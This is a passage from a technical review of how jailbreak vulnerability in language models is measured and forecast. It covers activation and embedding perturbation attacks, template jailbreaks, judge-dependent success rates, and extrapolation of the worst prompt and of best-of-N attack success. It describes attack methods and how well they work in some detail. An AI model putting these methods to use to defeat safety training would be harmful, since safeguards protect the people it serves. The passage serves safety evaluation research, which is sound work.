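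The failure also does not show that the log-derivative was small, because the method uses absolute differences between scores. If noise raises p from 0.0001 to 0.001, log p rises by 2.3 nats, yet all eight noisy copies will still draw refusals more than 99% of the time. Saglam and Kalogerias point out that the score differences shrink to noise when the usual responses are already safe, and they found that scores changed steeply near the boundary between refusal and compliance. The logistic curve has the same shape on an absolute scale, so p could be flat in the refusal region while log p still changes steadily.

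A similar flat region surrounds a model's weights, but whether it appears depends on the scale used to score the answers. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of open models and scored each answer as either right or wrong, or safe or unsafe. For Qwen2.5-7B, they found with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. On benchmarks based on the likelihood of answers, they saw smooth changes instead of a flat region.

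They argue that the flat region is not only an effect of thresholds, because answers within it often changed in wording but stayed correct. That may be true for mathematics or coding. For rare harmful outputs, though, a score based on one response per request cannot detect a rise in p from one in a billion to one in a thousand.

### Average directions and the worst one

Random changes are a poor test of what a chosen change could do, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so a small random change to one activation typically has 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of the effect of an equally long change along the gradient. If log p were linear and the best direction added 13 nats, a typical random direction would add or subtract about 0.2. The embeddings of a 20-token prompt contain 81,920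 numbers, which lowers the fraction to about 1/286.

A model can therefore be insensitive on average and very sensitive in its worst direction. The length of the gradient of log p measures sensitivity in that direction, while a test with random noise measures something close to the average.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, compared the two inside the model. For 100 harmful requests from the benchmark AdvBench, they added a vector to the activations at one layer while the model wrote its response, and repeated this for every layer of 12 open models. The main experiment used random vectors. On four models, they also tried vectors chosen using a gradient. The table gives the share of requests that drew an unsafe response when the vector was added at the most vulnerable layer, then the share that drew one at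 one or more layers. "Base" models have not been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

| Model | Random, best layer | Gradient, best layer | Random, any layer | Gradient, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 45% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 69% | 64% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 55% | 73% | 96% | 100% |

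For the two safety-trained models, the gradient made attacks much more successful at the best layer. It is surprising that random vectors worked at all, given the broad refusal region that Saglam and Kalogerias describe. They probably worked because they were large. Gu and colleagues rescale each vector to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation it is added to, which makes the two exactly the same length, although they call the shifts minor. A change that large is well outside the neighbourhood that a derivative describes.

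The gap between random and gradient-chosen vectors is also less certain than it appears in the table. When Gu and colleagues repeated the random experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three different random seeds, the success rates at the best layer were 42%, 56% and 65%. Compared with the average of these three rates, 54%, the gradient's advantage is 28 percentage points rather than 41. Their formula, as printed, also moves the activation in the direction that, to first order, makes the compliant reply less likely. Either the formula is misprinted or the steps are too large for the gradient to predict their effect.

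The figures for "any layer" deserve less weight than those for the best layer. The judge matched human labels on only 79 of 100 test responses, and it had about 30 chances per request to make a mistake. If it wrongly called 5% of safe responses unsafe, 76% of requests would have at least one apparent success across 28 layers even if the attack never worked.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) gives a better idea of how small a step in the worst direction can be enough for a jailbreak. It reports that attacks that optimise the prompt's embeddings without restriction essentially always succeed, whatever defence the model has, and that the successful embeddings have almost the same length and direction as the originals. To see any difference between defences, the researchers had to limit the attacker to a small part of each embedding, for example 112 of its 3,584 numbers in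 Gemma 2 9B.

The failed reversal in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* is consistent with the success of the embedding attacks because the two methods obtain their gradients differently. An attacker with the model's weights can compute the exact gradient for a specified harmful reply, even if the model would almost never produce that reply. Saglam and Kalogerias estimated theirs from sampled responses, which are nearly all refusals when p is small. Their result therefore shows that a search that uses little compute and has no access to the model's gradients gets little signal, while the embedding attacks show that a small change to the embeddings can still stop the model from refusing.

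The same contrast appears in the weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues moved the weights in random directions, then equally far along the most damaging direction they could find. Along that direction, performance collapsed at the smallest distance they tested. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights in nearly the direction most damaging to safety, while its mathematics and coding scores stayed intact.

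### Words that are not in the prompt yet

Many jailbreaks add new text around a request, but a slope with respect to the request's existing words doesn't measure the effect of that addition. For example, measuring the effect of changing each token in a ten-word request wouldn't show the effect of placing a 200-word story in front of it.

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, treat the words a jailbreak adds as extra dimensions. They pad the plain request with blank embeddings until it is as long as the jailbreak, then gradually change the embeddings to match the jailbreak's. They study "refusal-escape directions", small changes to the input that shift the model from refusing to answering while it still interprets the request as harmful. In their experiments, such a direction appeared only after they added the blank tokens. Their definition guarantees this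 result, so the experiment does not measure how much fragility the added tokens create.

They also recorded how far along the path the first harmful response appeared. They tested five models against five kinds of attack, with 100 pairs of prompts for each combination. In each pair, the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak. In a substantial fraction of cases the first harmful response appeared in the first half of the path, and in many it appeared in the first 5%.

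Five percent of the path may not be a small step for the model, so this does not establish that a slope at the start would have given ample warning. These models rescale each token's activations before processing them, which can undo much of the shrinkage when a new token has only 5% of its normal size. The model's effective input might then be close to the full jailbreak. The points in between also do not correspond to any text a user could type.

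All the pairs were successful jailbreaks, so the experiment cannot show whether jailbreaks succeed more often on requests with steeper initial slopes. Chen, Liu and Cao did not compare the size of the initial slope with the point at which the model complied, which would have been a more direct test.

### When p has almost no room left

Measuring the whole rise in log p instead of its starting slope has a different problem, because the rise has a maximum set by the baseline. Since p cannot exceed 1, the log ratio of p after the attack to p before it cannot exceed −log of the baseline p. If an attack brings p close to 1, the log ratio is close to that maximum and mostly measures how rare the harmful output was before the attack.

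Suppose one model has a baseline probability of harmful output of 0.000001 and another has a baseline of 0.01, and the same template raises both to 0.9. The log ratios are 13.7 and 4.5 nats. By this measure the first model looks three times as fragile, although it is just as vulnerable to the template and much safer without it.

An experiment by Kapoor and colleagues shows the effect in real models. They applied 18 jailbreak templates, including role-play, hypothetical framing and prescribed output formats, to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. In the table, the "before" column gives the estimated probability of a harmful continuation for the plain requests, and the "after" column gives it for the most effective template. The other columns follow from these two.

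| Model | Before | After | Absolute rise | Log ratio (nats) | Rise in log-odds | Maximum log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 0.902 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 0.571 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 6.2 |

The log ratio is sensible for the Qwen models, which have the largest rise on every measure, but misleading for Llama and Mistral. Llama has the lowest probability before and after the attack, yet its log ratio is more than three times Mistral's. Mistral's log ratio could not have exceeded 1.6 nats even if every template had worked every time. Llama has the smallest absolute rise, which is consistent with its low final probability.

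Switching to log-odds removes the ceiling, because log-odds rise without limit as p approaches 1. But Llama's rise is still larger than Mistral's, because its low baseline adds just as much to the rise in log-odds as to the rise in log-probability.

Dividing each log ratio by its maximum puts the four models in order of final probability, to within rounding, but does not give the right order in general. The result is 98% for both Qwen models, 84% for Mistral and 69% for Llama. However, a rise from 0.000001 to 0.001 is 50% of the maximum log ratio and a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 is 48%, although the second prompt ends up 300 times as likely to produce harm.

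At saturation, a high log ratio means that the plain request was well protected before the attack removed that protection. Users without the template still face it. A developer who made the plain request even safer but left the model vulnerable to the template would raise the log ratio without weakening anyone's protection.

### How the cut-offs affect the baseline

The Qwen and Llama baselines are small enough that the estimation method matters. To keep the calculation manageable, Kapoor and colleagues expand only the most likely tokens at each step, keeping enough to cover 99% of the probability but never more than two. They stop after eight tokens. They count everything they drop as unknown, so it adds nothing to the harmful probability.

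If a model puts 99.2% of its probability on the first word of a refusal, the 99% rule keeps only that word. The estimate then omits every compliant answer that begins differently, though together these could make up 0.8% of responses. Over eight steps, this rule alone can leave out up to 7.7% of the probability. In the extreme case where all of that was harmful, Qwen2.5-7B's baseline would be 0.081 instead of 0.004, and its log ratio would fall from 5.4 to about 2.4 nats. The two-token limit can leave out still more probability.

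The same error hardly affects the figure after the attack, which could rise only from 0.907 to 1, increasing its logarithm by 0.1 nats. As with importance sampling, nearly all the uncertainty in the log ratio comes from the baseline. The absolute rise is much less sensitive to the error, since it would still be at least 0.82.

Stopping after eight tokens can cause an error in the other direction, because the judge labels only the opening of a reply, and a reply that begins agreeably may turn into a refusal or useless advice. To check their estimates against complete responses, Kapoor and colleagues combined 30 of the requests with each of the 18 templates and drew 100 responses to every combination. A separate classifier judged these responses.

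Across the 540 combinations for each model, the rank correlation between the estimated probability and the observed success rate was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.61 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orderings were identical. Picking the template with the highest estimate for each request gave success rates 2.6 to 7.4 times as high as picking one at random. The estimates are useful for ranking attacks, but they are too rough for 0.004 to be treated as an exact baseline.

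Llama's results also show how the usual success rate can saturate. At least one template produced a harmful response from Llama for 76.7% of requests, consistent with 23 of the 30, and the other three models reached 100%. These rates look far worse than a probability of 0.144, but each request had 1,800 chances to produce a harmful response. A request with a p of 0.001 under every template would have produced at least one 83% of the time. With so many attempts, the success rate cannot distinguish Mistral from Qwen, although their estimated probabilities differ.

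### A steep direction may match no text

Someone who can only type a prompt cannot move the embeddings in an arbitrary direction. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, they can use only about 100,000 points in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, the changes that made responses safe left every altered embedding closer to its original token than to any other, so converting the embeddings back into text would have returned the original prompt.

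An ordinary user may therefore be unable to make a change that works in the embeddings, and a change that works in the activations may be hard to produce with any prompt. Gu and colleagues ran a short automated search for adversarial text on six models, which succeeded on 14% to 38% of requests. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it succeeded on 14%, compared with 82% for gradient-chosen vectors at the best layer. A longer search might have succeeded more often, but the gap suggests that a steep slope inside the model can overstate the danger from people who can only use a chat window.

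An attacker can also skip the search entirely by copying a template that somebody else found. Kapoor and colleagues compared their 18 fixed templates with automated attacks that rewrite a prompt in response to the model's replies. They ran one of these attacks, limited to 12 queries per request, in two versions. The usual version keeps the rewrites that a judge rates highest, and the other keeps those with the highest estimated probability of a harmful continuation. On Qwen2.5-7B, both versions failed in 48% of paired runs, although the fixed templates had produced at least one harmful response to every request tested. The comparison is uneven because the automated attacks had far fewer attempts and had to meet a stricter standard. Even so, a model that resists a brief search may still be vulnerable to a template that is already known.

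In the automated attacks, using the probability of a harmful opening instead of the judge's rating to decide which rewrites to develop worked about as well, with success rates of 58.3% and 57.0% on Llama and 62.5% and 65.8% on Mistral. The two versions found partly different jailbreaks. But when Kapoor and colleagues also used the probability to choose the final prompt, success on Llama fell to 24.1%. A prompt can make a harmful opening very likely without leading to a full harmful answer.

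The direction that helps at one prompt may also not help at another. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict success from a model's hidden states. They then used the probes to alter those states. Alterations based on non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects than those based on linear probes, which use the same direction everywhere. A slope measured at the plain request could therefore point the wrong way once the prompt has changed substantially.

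### Do local measures predict which models fall?

Ideally, researchers would measure the slope for many prompts or models, attack them all in the same way and check whether those with steeper slopes were easier to jailbreak. The closest published test compares models rather than prompts, and uses attacks that need little compute instead of slopes. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) ran six attack methods against 33 open models with 300 harmful requests. Each request had 727 adversarial versions, making more than 7 million attempts in total. An attack on a request counted as successful if any version worked.

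Of three quick tests, sending the plain request and taking a single greedy response best predicted how the results ranked across model families, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Using gradients to optimise the prompt's embeddings gave a correlation of 0.90, and forcing the model to begin its reply with agreement gave 0.79. The plain-request test took about one second per request on a powerful chip, while the full set of attacks took about 29 minutes.

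This result is a problem for the relative measure. Attacks generally succeeded more often on the models that gave more harmful answers to plain requests, whereas a log ratio tends to be larger for models with a low baseline. Suppose attacks raise one model's rate of harmful answers from 0.5% to 60% and another's from 5% to 95%. The log ratios are 4.8 and 2.9 nats, so the first model looks more fragile, although the second gives harmful answers more often both before and after the attacks.

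The advantage of plain requests has limits. Most models answered fewer than 5% of them harmfully, so the test helped rank models by attack success rate but gave little information about the size of that rate. Among variants of Llama 3 8B, the linear correlation was only 0.62. With fewer than 50 requests, many models gave no harmful answers, and the embedding attack ranked the models better. Beyer and colleagues expect the plain test to need more requests as models become safer. The gradient-based test might then regain its advantage, because it can produce a signal even when a model refuses every plain request.

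A measure based on random changes has also had some success in predicting the effect of harmful fine-tuning. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced the VISAGE score, which summarises how safe a model remains when its weights move in random directions. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that models with higher scores need more harmful training data before their safety training breaks down. Average sensitivity to random changes can evidently help predict the effect of a deliberate attack, even though fine-tuning does not move the weights in a random direction. However, VISAGE is an average over a sizeable region, not a derivative at a point.

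None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, computes both the log-derivative and the absolute derivative for the same prompts or models and checks which better predicts attack success. Such a comparison would also need to include the baseline probability p as a predictor, because the absolute derivative contains p as a factor and could predict attack success merely because p does. To be useful, either derivative would have to improve on the predictions made from p alone, for example by predicting which of two requests with the same p will be jailbroken first.

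### Measuring changes that people actually make

A supporter of relative measures can reply that testers don't have to use an infinitesimal change. They can instead compute log ratios for a fixed set of paraphrases, translations and known templates. This detects an effective template in the set even when the slope at the original prompt is small, and it ignores steep directions that don't correspond to real text. Kapoor and colleagues' data already allow this calculation. For Qwen2.5-7B it gives a log ratio of 5.4 nats, which correctly indicates that the model's refusals are easy to get around.

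This answers the objection about distance for the changes in the set, but not for a template that nobody has tried. Saturation is still a problem, though a tester can reduce it by choosing milder changes, such as ordinary rewrites, that leave p well below 1. The log ratio for these changes measures how quickly the protection begins to weaken, without the ceiling dominating the result. For strong attacks, a tester needs a different measure, such as how many different prompts an attacker must try before p exceeds 10%. Kapoor and colleagues' measure is suited to this because it records the highest harmful probability found for each number of queries.

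Log ratios over finite changes also depend heavily on the judge. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) compared eight language models as judges of the same jailbreak responses. On one dataset, the measured attack success rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, a log ratio of 3.2 nats, mainly because three judges classed compliant answers as evasive. Using the same judge before and after an attack does not solve this, because a judge that misses most compliant answers to a role-play template, but few of those to the plain request, will make the template look much weaker than it is.

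The choice of judge can change an attack's measured success rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. Attacks that used languages with little training data had an average success rate of 96.0% when the researchers judged responses by keywords, and 2.7% when a language model judged them by StrongREJECT's instructions. If the baseline were 0.004 under both judges, the log ratio would be 5.5 nats with the keyword judge and 1.9 nats with the language model. Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two other attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts, so two testers can compare their log ratios only if they used the same judge and gave the attacker the same budget.

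## Predicting the worst prompt from the spread across many prompts

The slope at one prompt doesn't show whether a different prompt would make the harmful output far more likely. A developer can instead measure p for many prompts and extrapolate from the spread of the highest values to the worst prompt in a much larger, untested set. This requires no derivative or baseline prompt, but it still uses the logarithm of p because the values can differ by many orders of magnitude.

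Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed such a method, mostly at Anthropic. They call a prompt's p its elicitation probability. After measuring it for each prompt in an evaluation set, they convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The inner part, −log p, is the distance in nats between p and certainty, which is 13.8 for one in a million and 0.69 for one half. The outer logarithm turns equal ratios of that distance into equal differences in score, and the outer minus sign gives riskier prompts higher scores. The score rises without limit as p approaches 1, so it avoids the ceiling that distorts log ratios. A small change in the score equals the change in log p divided by −log p, which is the largest increase in log p still possible for that prompt.

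Next, Jones and colleagues rank the prompts by score. In a set of 1,000, one prompt in 1,000 scores at least as high as the top prompt, two in 1,000 score at least as high as the second, and so on. They take the ten highest scores, fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares against the scores, and extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score at that point is their forecast for the worst of n prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line, because in a broad class of distributions the share above a high level falls roughly exponentially.

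A straight line in these coordinates means that the worst prompt's distance from certainty shrinks as a power of n:

−log p(worst of n) = C / n^g,

where the fitted line determines the constants C and g. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has p = 0.000001 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 0.0001. The distance has shrunk by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2 nats. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a p of about 0.002, and the worst of 100,000 about 0.017. A second model might look less safe at first, with 0.0001 for the worst of 100 and 0.0002 for the worst of 1,000. But the same calculation puts its worst of 100,000 at only 0.0007.

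The theory does not guarantee that a particular model's scores belong to this class. If no prompt from a given source could raise p above 0.01, the line would eventually predict values that are too high. The ten points also cover only a tenfold range of shares, and the forecast may extend a hundredfold or more beyond it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 prompts designed to obtain the answer. They removed prompts that already contained the key word of the answer, then divided the rest into small evaluation sets and much larger sets to simulate deployment. They tested several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku.

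The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten. In the first three rows, the simpler method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten. In the last row, it assumes that the worst deployment prompt will be no worse than the worst evaluation prompt.

| Forecast | Evaluation prompts | Deployment prompts | Error, top-ten line | Error, simpler method |
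|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a fixed harmful sentence | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts whose key-word probability exceeds a threshold | 100–1,000 | up to 100,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one fixed harmful sentence | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest p, from repeated sampling | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

An error of 1.7 means the forecast was off by a factor of 50. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the error in the first row fell to between 1.2 and 1.5, or a factor of 16 to 29. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average absolute error in the first row was below 0.02, but nearly all the probabilities were so small that a method could achieve this by always forecasting zero.

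The line underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. Jones and colleagues compare these rates with an ideal of 50%. But even a perfect estimate of the level that one prompt in n exceeds would be lower than the worst of n prompts about 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of them exceeds it. By that standard, the line is more biased towards overestimation than the 50% benchmark suggests, which is the better direction to err in for a safety test.

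### Replacing the stand-in for harm

Most of these forecasts predict the probability of one fixed sentence that answers the question, rather than the harmful-output probability p itself. Jones and colleagues mainly used this substitute because measuring p by repeated sampling for 100,000 prompts would take a lot of compute. A model can compute the fixed sentence's probability in a single pass, without generating anything. But the same information can take many forms, and a prompt that usually draws a numbered list of instructions might make the fixed sentence extremely unlikely. The substitute can therefore rank prompts wrongly as well as understate p. Jones and colleagues plot its values on axes that reach down to 10⁻⁴⁰.

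The second stand-in is the probability of the key word once the model has written the beginning of the sentence. It gives larger values, but a real attacker could exploit it only by forcing the start of the reply.

The quantity measured in the last row of the table is the closest to p. Jones and colleagues drew 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where harmful ones were very scarce, and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. A refusal that mentioned the word would count too. The error of 0.17 is a factor of about 1.5, far smaller than the error in the first row. But these forecasts extended to at most 10,000 prompts, and sampling could detect only fairly high values of p, which left less room for errors of many orders of magnitude.

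Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-in with their importance-sampling estimates of p, which cover every wording that the judge counts as harmful. They tested forecasts on their 7,725 rewritten requests, using a random 30% (about 2,300) as the evaluation set and the other 70% (about 5,400) as unseen prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with p no higher than a threshold τ, then

P(worst of n prompts exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n.

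The formula holds because the worst prompt stays below τ only if all n prompts do. For example, if 1% of evaluation prompts have p above 0.1, the chance that at least one new prompt has p above 0.1 is 39% for 50 new prompts and 99% for 500.

Angell and colleagues report that the evaluation set reliably approximated the unseen prompts at different thresholds. They give no average error to compare with that of Jones and colleagues. Their test was also easier in two ways. They took F directly from the evaluation set without extending its tail, so the formula gives a probability of zero for any threshold above the highest p already measured. They also split the rewrites at random, and because each request had 25, almost every request had rewrites in both sets. The result shows that a sample of wordings can predict other wordings of the same requests. Testing whether it can predict new requests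 would require holding back all 25 rewrites of some requests.

They suggest that their estimates could improve the method of Jones and colleagues, but they did not fit a tail line to those estimates. Doing so would be the more useful test, because the line would forecast values of p higher than any in the evaluation set.

### Repeating every request

Forecasts of the worst prompt depend on the prompts most likely to produce a harmful output. If an attacker instead repeats every request on a list, the easy ones soon succeed, and further successes depend on the hardest ones. The share of requests that still haven't succeeded after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over the list, where p is a request's chance of succeeding on each attempt.

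Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The unbroken share then falls approximately as a power of k, which gives a simple forecast:

unbroken after N attempts = (unbroken after n attempts) · (n/N)^α.

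The exponent α is small if many requests have p close to zero. If α = 0.4 and 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, about 8% would still be unbroken after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The error rose to 12.04 points when they took each request's observed rate as its true p, because this treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as permanently safe. The ranking of attacks also depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters was less effective than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but more effective by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

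Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, work from Harvard's Kempner Institute, found a similar power law without an attack but a faster one under some attacks. They write the unbroken share as roughly

C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk),

where μ is zero without an attack. Their explanation concerns the safest prompts. If some prompts have p arbitrarily close to zero, a few will survive any number of attempts, and the unbroken share falls only as a power of k. A strong attack can raise p above some minimum for every prompt. Each further attempt then removes at least a fixed fraction of the unbroken requests, which makes the decline exponential.

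The table shows an invented case with C = 1 and ν = 0.5. The attack changes only μ, from 0 to 0.01, which corresponds to a minimum p of about 1%.

| Attempts per request | Unbroken, no attack | Unbroken, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 29% |
| 100 | 10% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 0.00014% |

A forecast fitted to unattacked data would therefore be badly wrong about the attack after 1,000 attempts, even if it predicted ordinary repeated sampling well. A tester who collected data under the attack might still miss the problem by stopping at ten attempts. Halder and colleagues saw the exponential pattern in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while a stronger OpenAI model still followed the power law under attack. With so few models compared, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the model's strength.

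Researchers dispute whether the exponential is a property of the model. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that it can arise because the benchmark is finite. Once all but the hardest request have been broken, the unbroken share depends on that request alone and declines exponentially. In Biroli's data from 400 requests, the change to exponential decline came later when the list was longer, as this explanation predicts. But the attack in the main experiments added random noise to the prompt's embeddings, so the results do not settle whether the stronger attacks used by Halder and colleagues create a real minimum for p. Repeating those stronger attacks on much longer lists of requests would help to settle this.

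Biroli also disputes the fixed power law, arguing that the logarithm of a request's average p is roughly normally distributed across requests, so the exponent keeps growing with the number of attempts. After fitting to at most 100 altered versions of each request, Biroli forecast the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts. The forecasts for two Qwen models were typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta method. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single beta distribution also fails under a combined attack, where some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and the rest only rarely.

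The spread of log p matters as well as its average. In Biroli's model, if two language models have the same average log p, the one with the wider spread produces harmful outputs for more requests in the first few attempts, but it also resists more requests through a very long attack. A single slope or average would not show this difference.

### Counting harm and finding weak prompts

Total harm depends on the absolute probability p, because the expected number of harmful outputs is the sum of p over all the queries people send. In Angell and colleagues' example of a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, the expected number is one, but the chance of at least one harmful output is only 63%. Their footnote treats the two figures as equal, an approximation that works only when the expected number is well below one. The 63% figure also holds only if the outputs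 are independent, which the sum does not require.

Suppose a model update raises p from one in a billion to one in a million for a prompt that people send 1,000 times a day, and from 0.0010 to 0.0011 for a prompt that they send 100,000 times a day. The first change raises log p by 6.9 nats and adds about one harmful output every three years. The second raises it by only 0.1 nats but adds ten harmful outputs a day. If each harmful output does equal damage, a developer who wants fewer of them should deal with the second prompt first.

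OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations through a new model is designed for this kind of count. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the company's account of the method, reports that among categories of bad behaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

Finding the prompts that someone could most easily make worse requires looking at relative changes in p. The first prompt in the example contributes almost nothing to today's total, so it would never stand out in the count, but its thousandfold rise is a reason to check whether further edits would raise p again.

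Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to plan such a search. Given a fixed budget, a tester could have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a few prompts or the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku write 10 to 100 times as many. The forecasts were right about which model would find the more dangerous prompt 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In one case, Sonnet's worst prompts were more dangerous than Haiku's for the same number of prompts, and the danger increased faster as more were written. Haiku was still the better choice, as forecast, because the budget bought ten times as many Haiku prompts.

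### When attackers write different prompts

All these forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the ones already measured. Jones and colleagues drew both the measured and the future prompts from the same source, and state that they did not study what happens when the two differ. Even 90,000 more prompts from a model following the same instructions may never include a role-play template that someone invents next month. An attacker who knows a template as effective as the best one Kapoor and colleagues tested can use it on the first attempt. Feng and colleagues also warn that their fitted values apply to the requests they chose and may change with a different set.

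*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested forecasts on deployment prompts that differed from the prompts used to make them, using models that could leak a password. Each forecast used 44 prompts, all from the mildest of five kinds. The 891 deployment prompts came from the other four kinds and included four prompts made with GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a prompt. Before any training to make failures more predictable, the forecast was too low for the worst deployment prompt in 67 of 70 cases. In a wider scan, the mild prompts never raised the probability of a leak above 0.007, while the GCG prompts raised it above 0.5 for 25 of 40 passwords.

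A developer can include known attacks in the evaluation set, but the forecast then depends on how often each attack appears there. If 1% of evaluation prompts use a template that works half the time, the forecast is made as if one user in a hundred will try it, but once the template is public, a determined attacker will use it every time. Forecasting each kind of attack separately would avoid having to guess these proportions, though it could not cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

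Jones and colleagues also propose updating the forecasts after release, using the highest p among recent prompts to track the danger. This would let a developer notice a gradual change in what people send. It would give little warning of a template that raises p from 0.004 to 0.9 in one step, because the first prompt to show the jump would probably also get the harmful answer.
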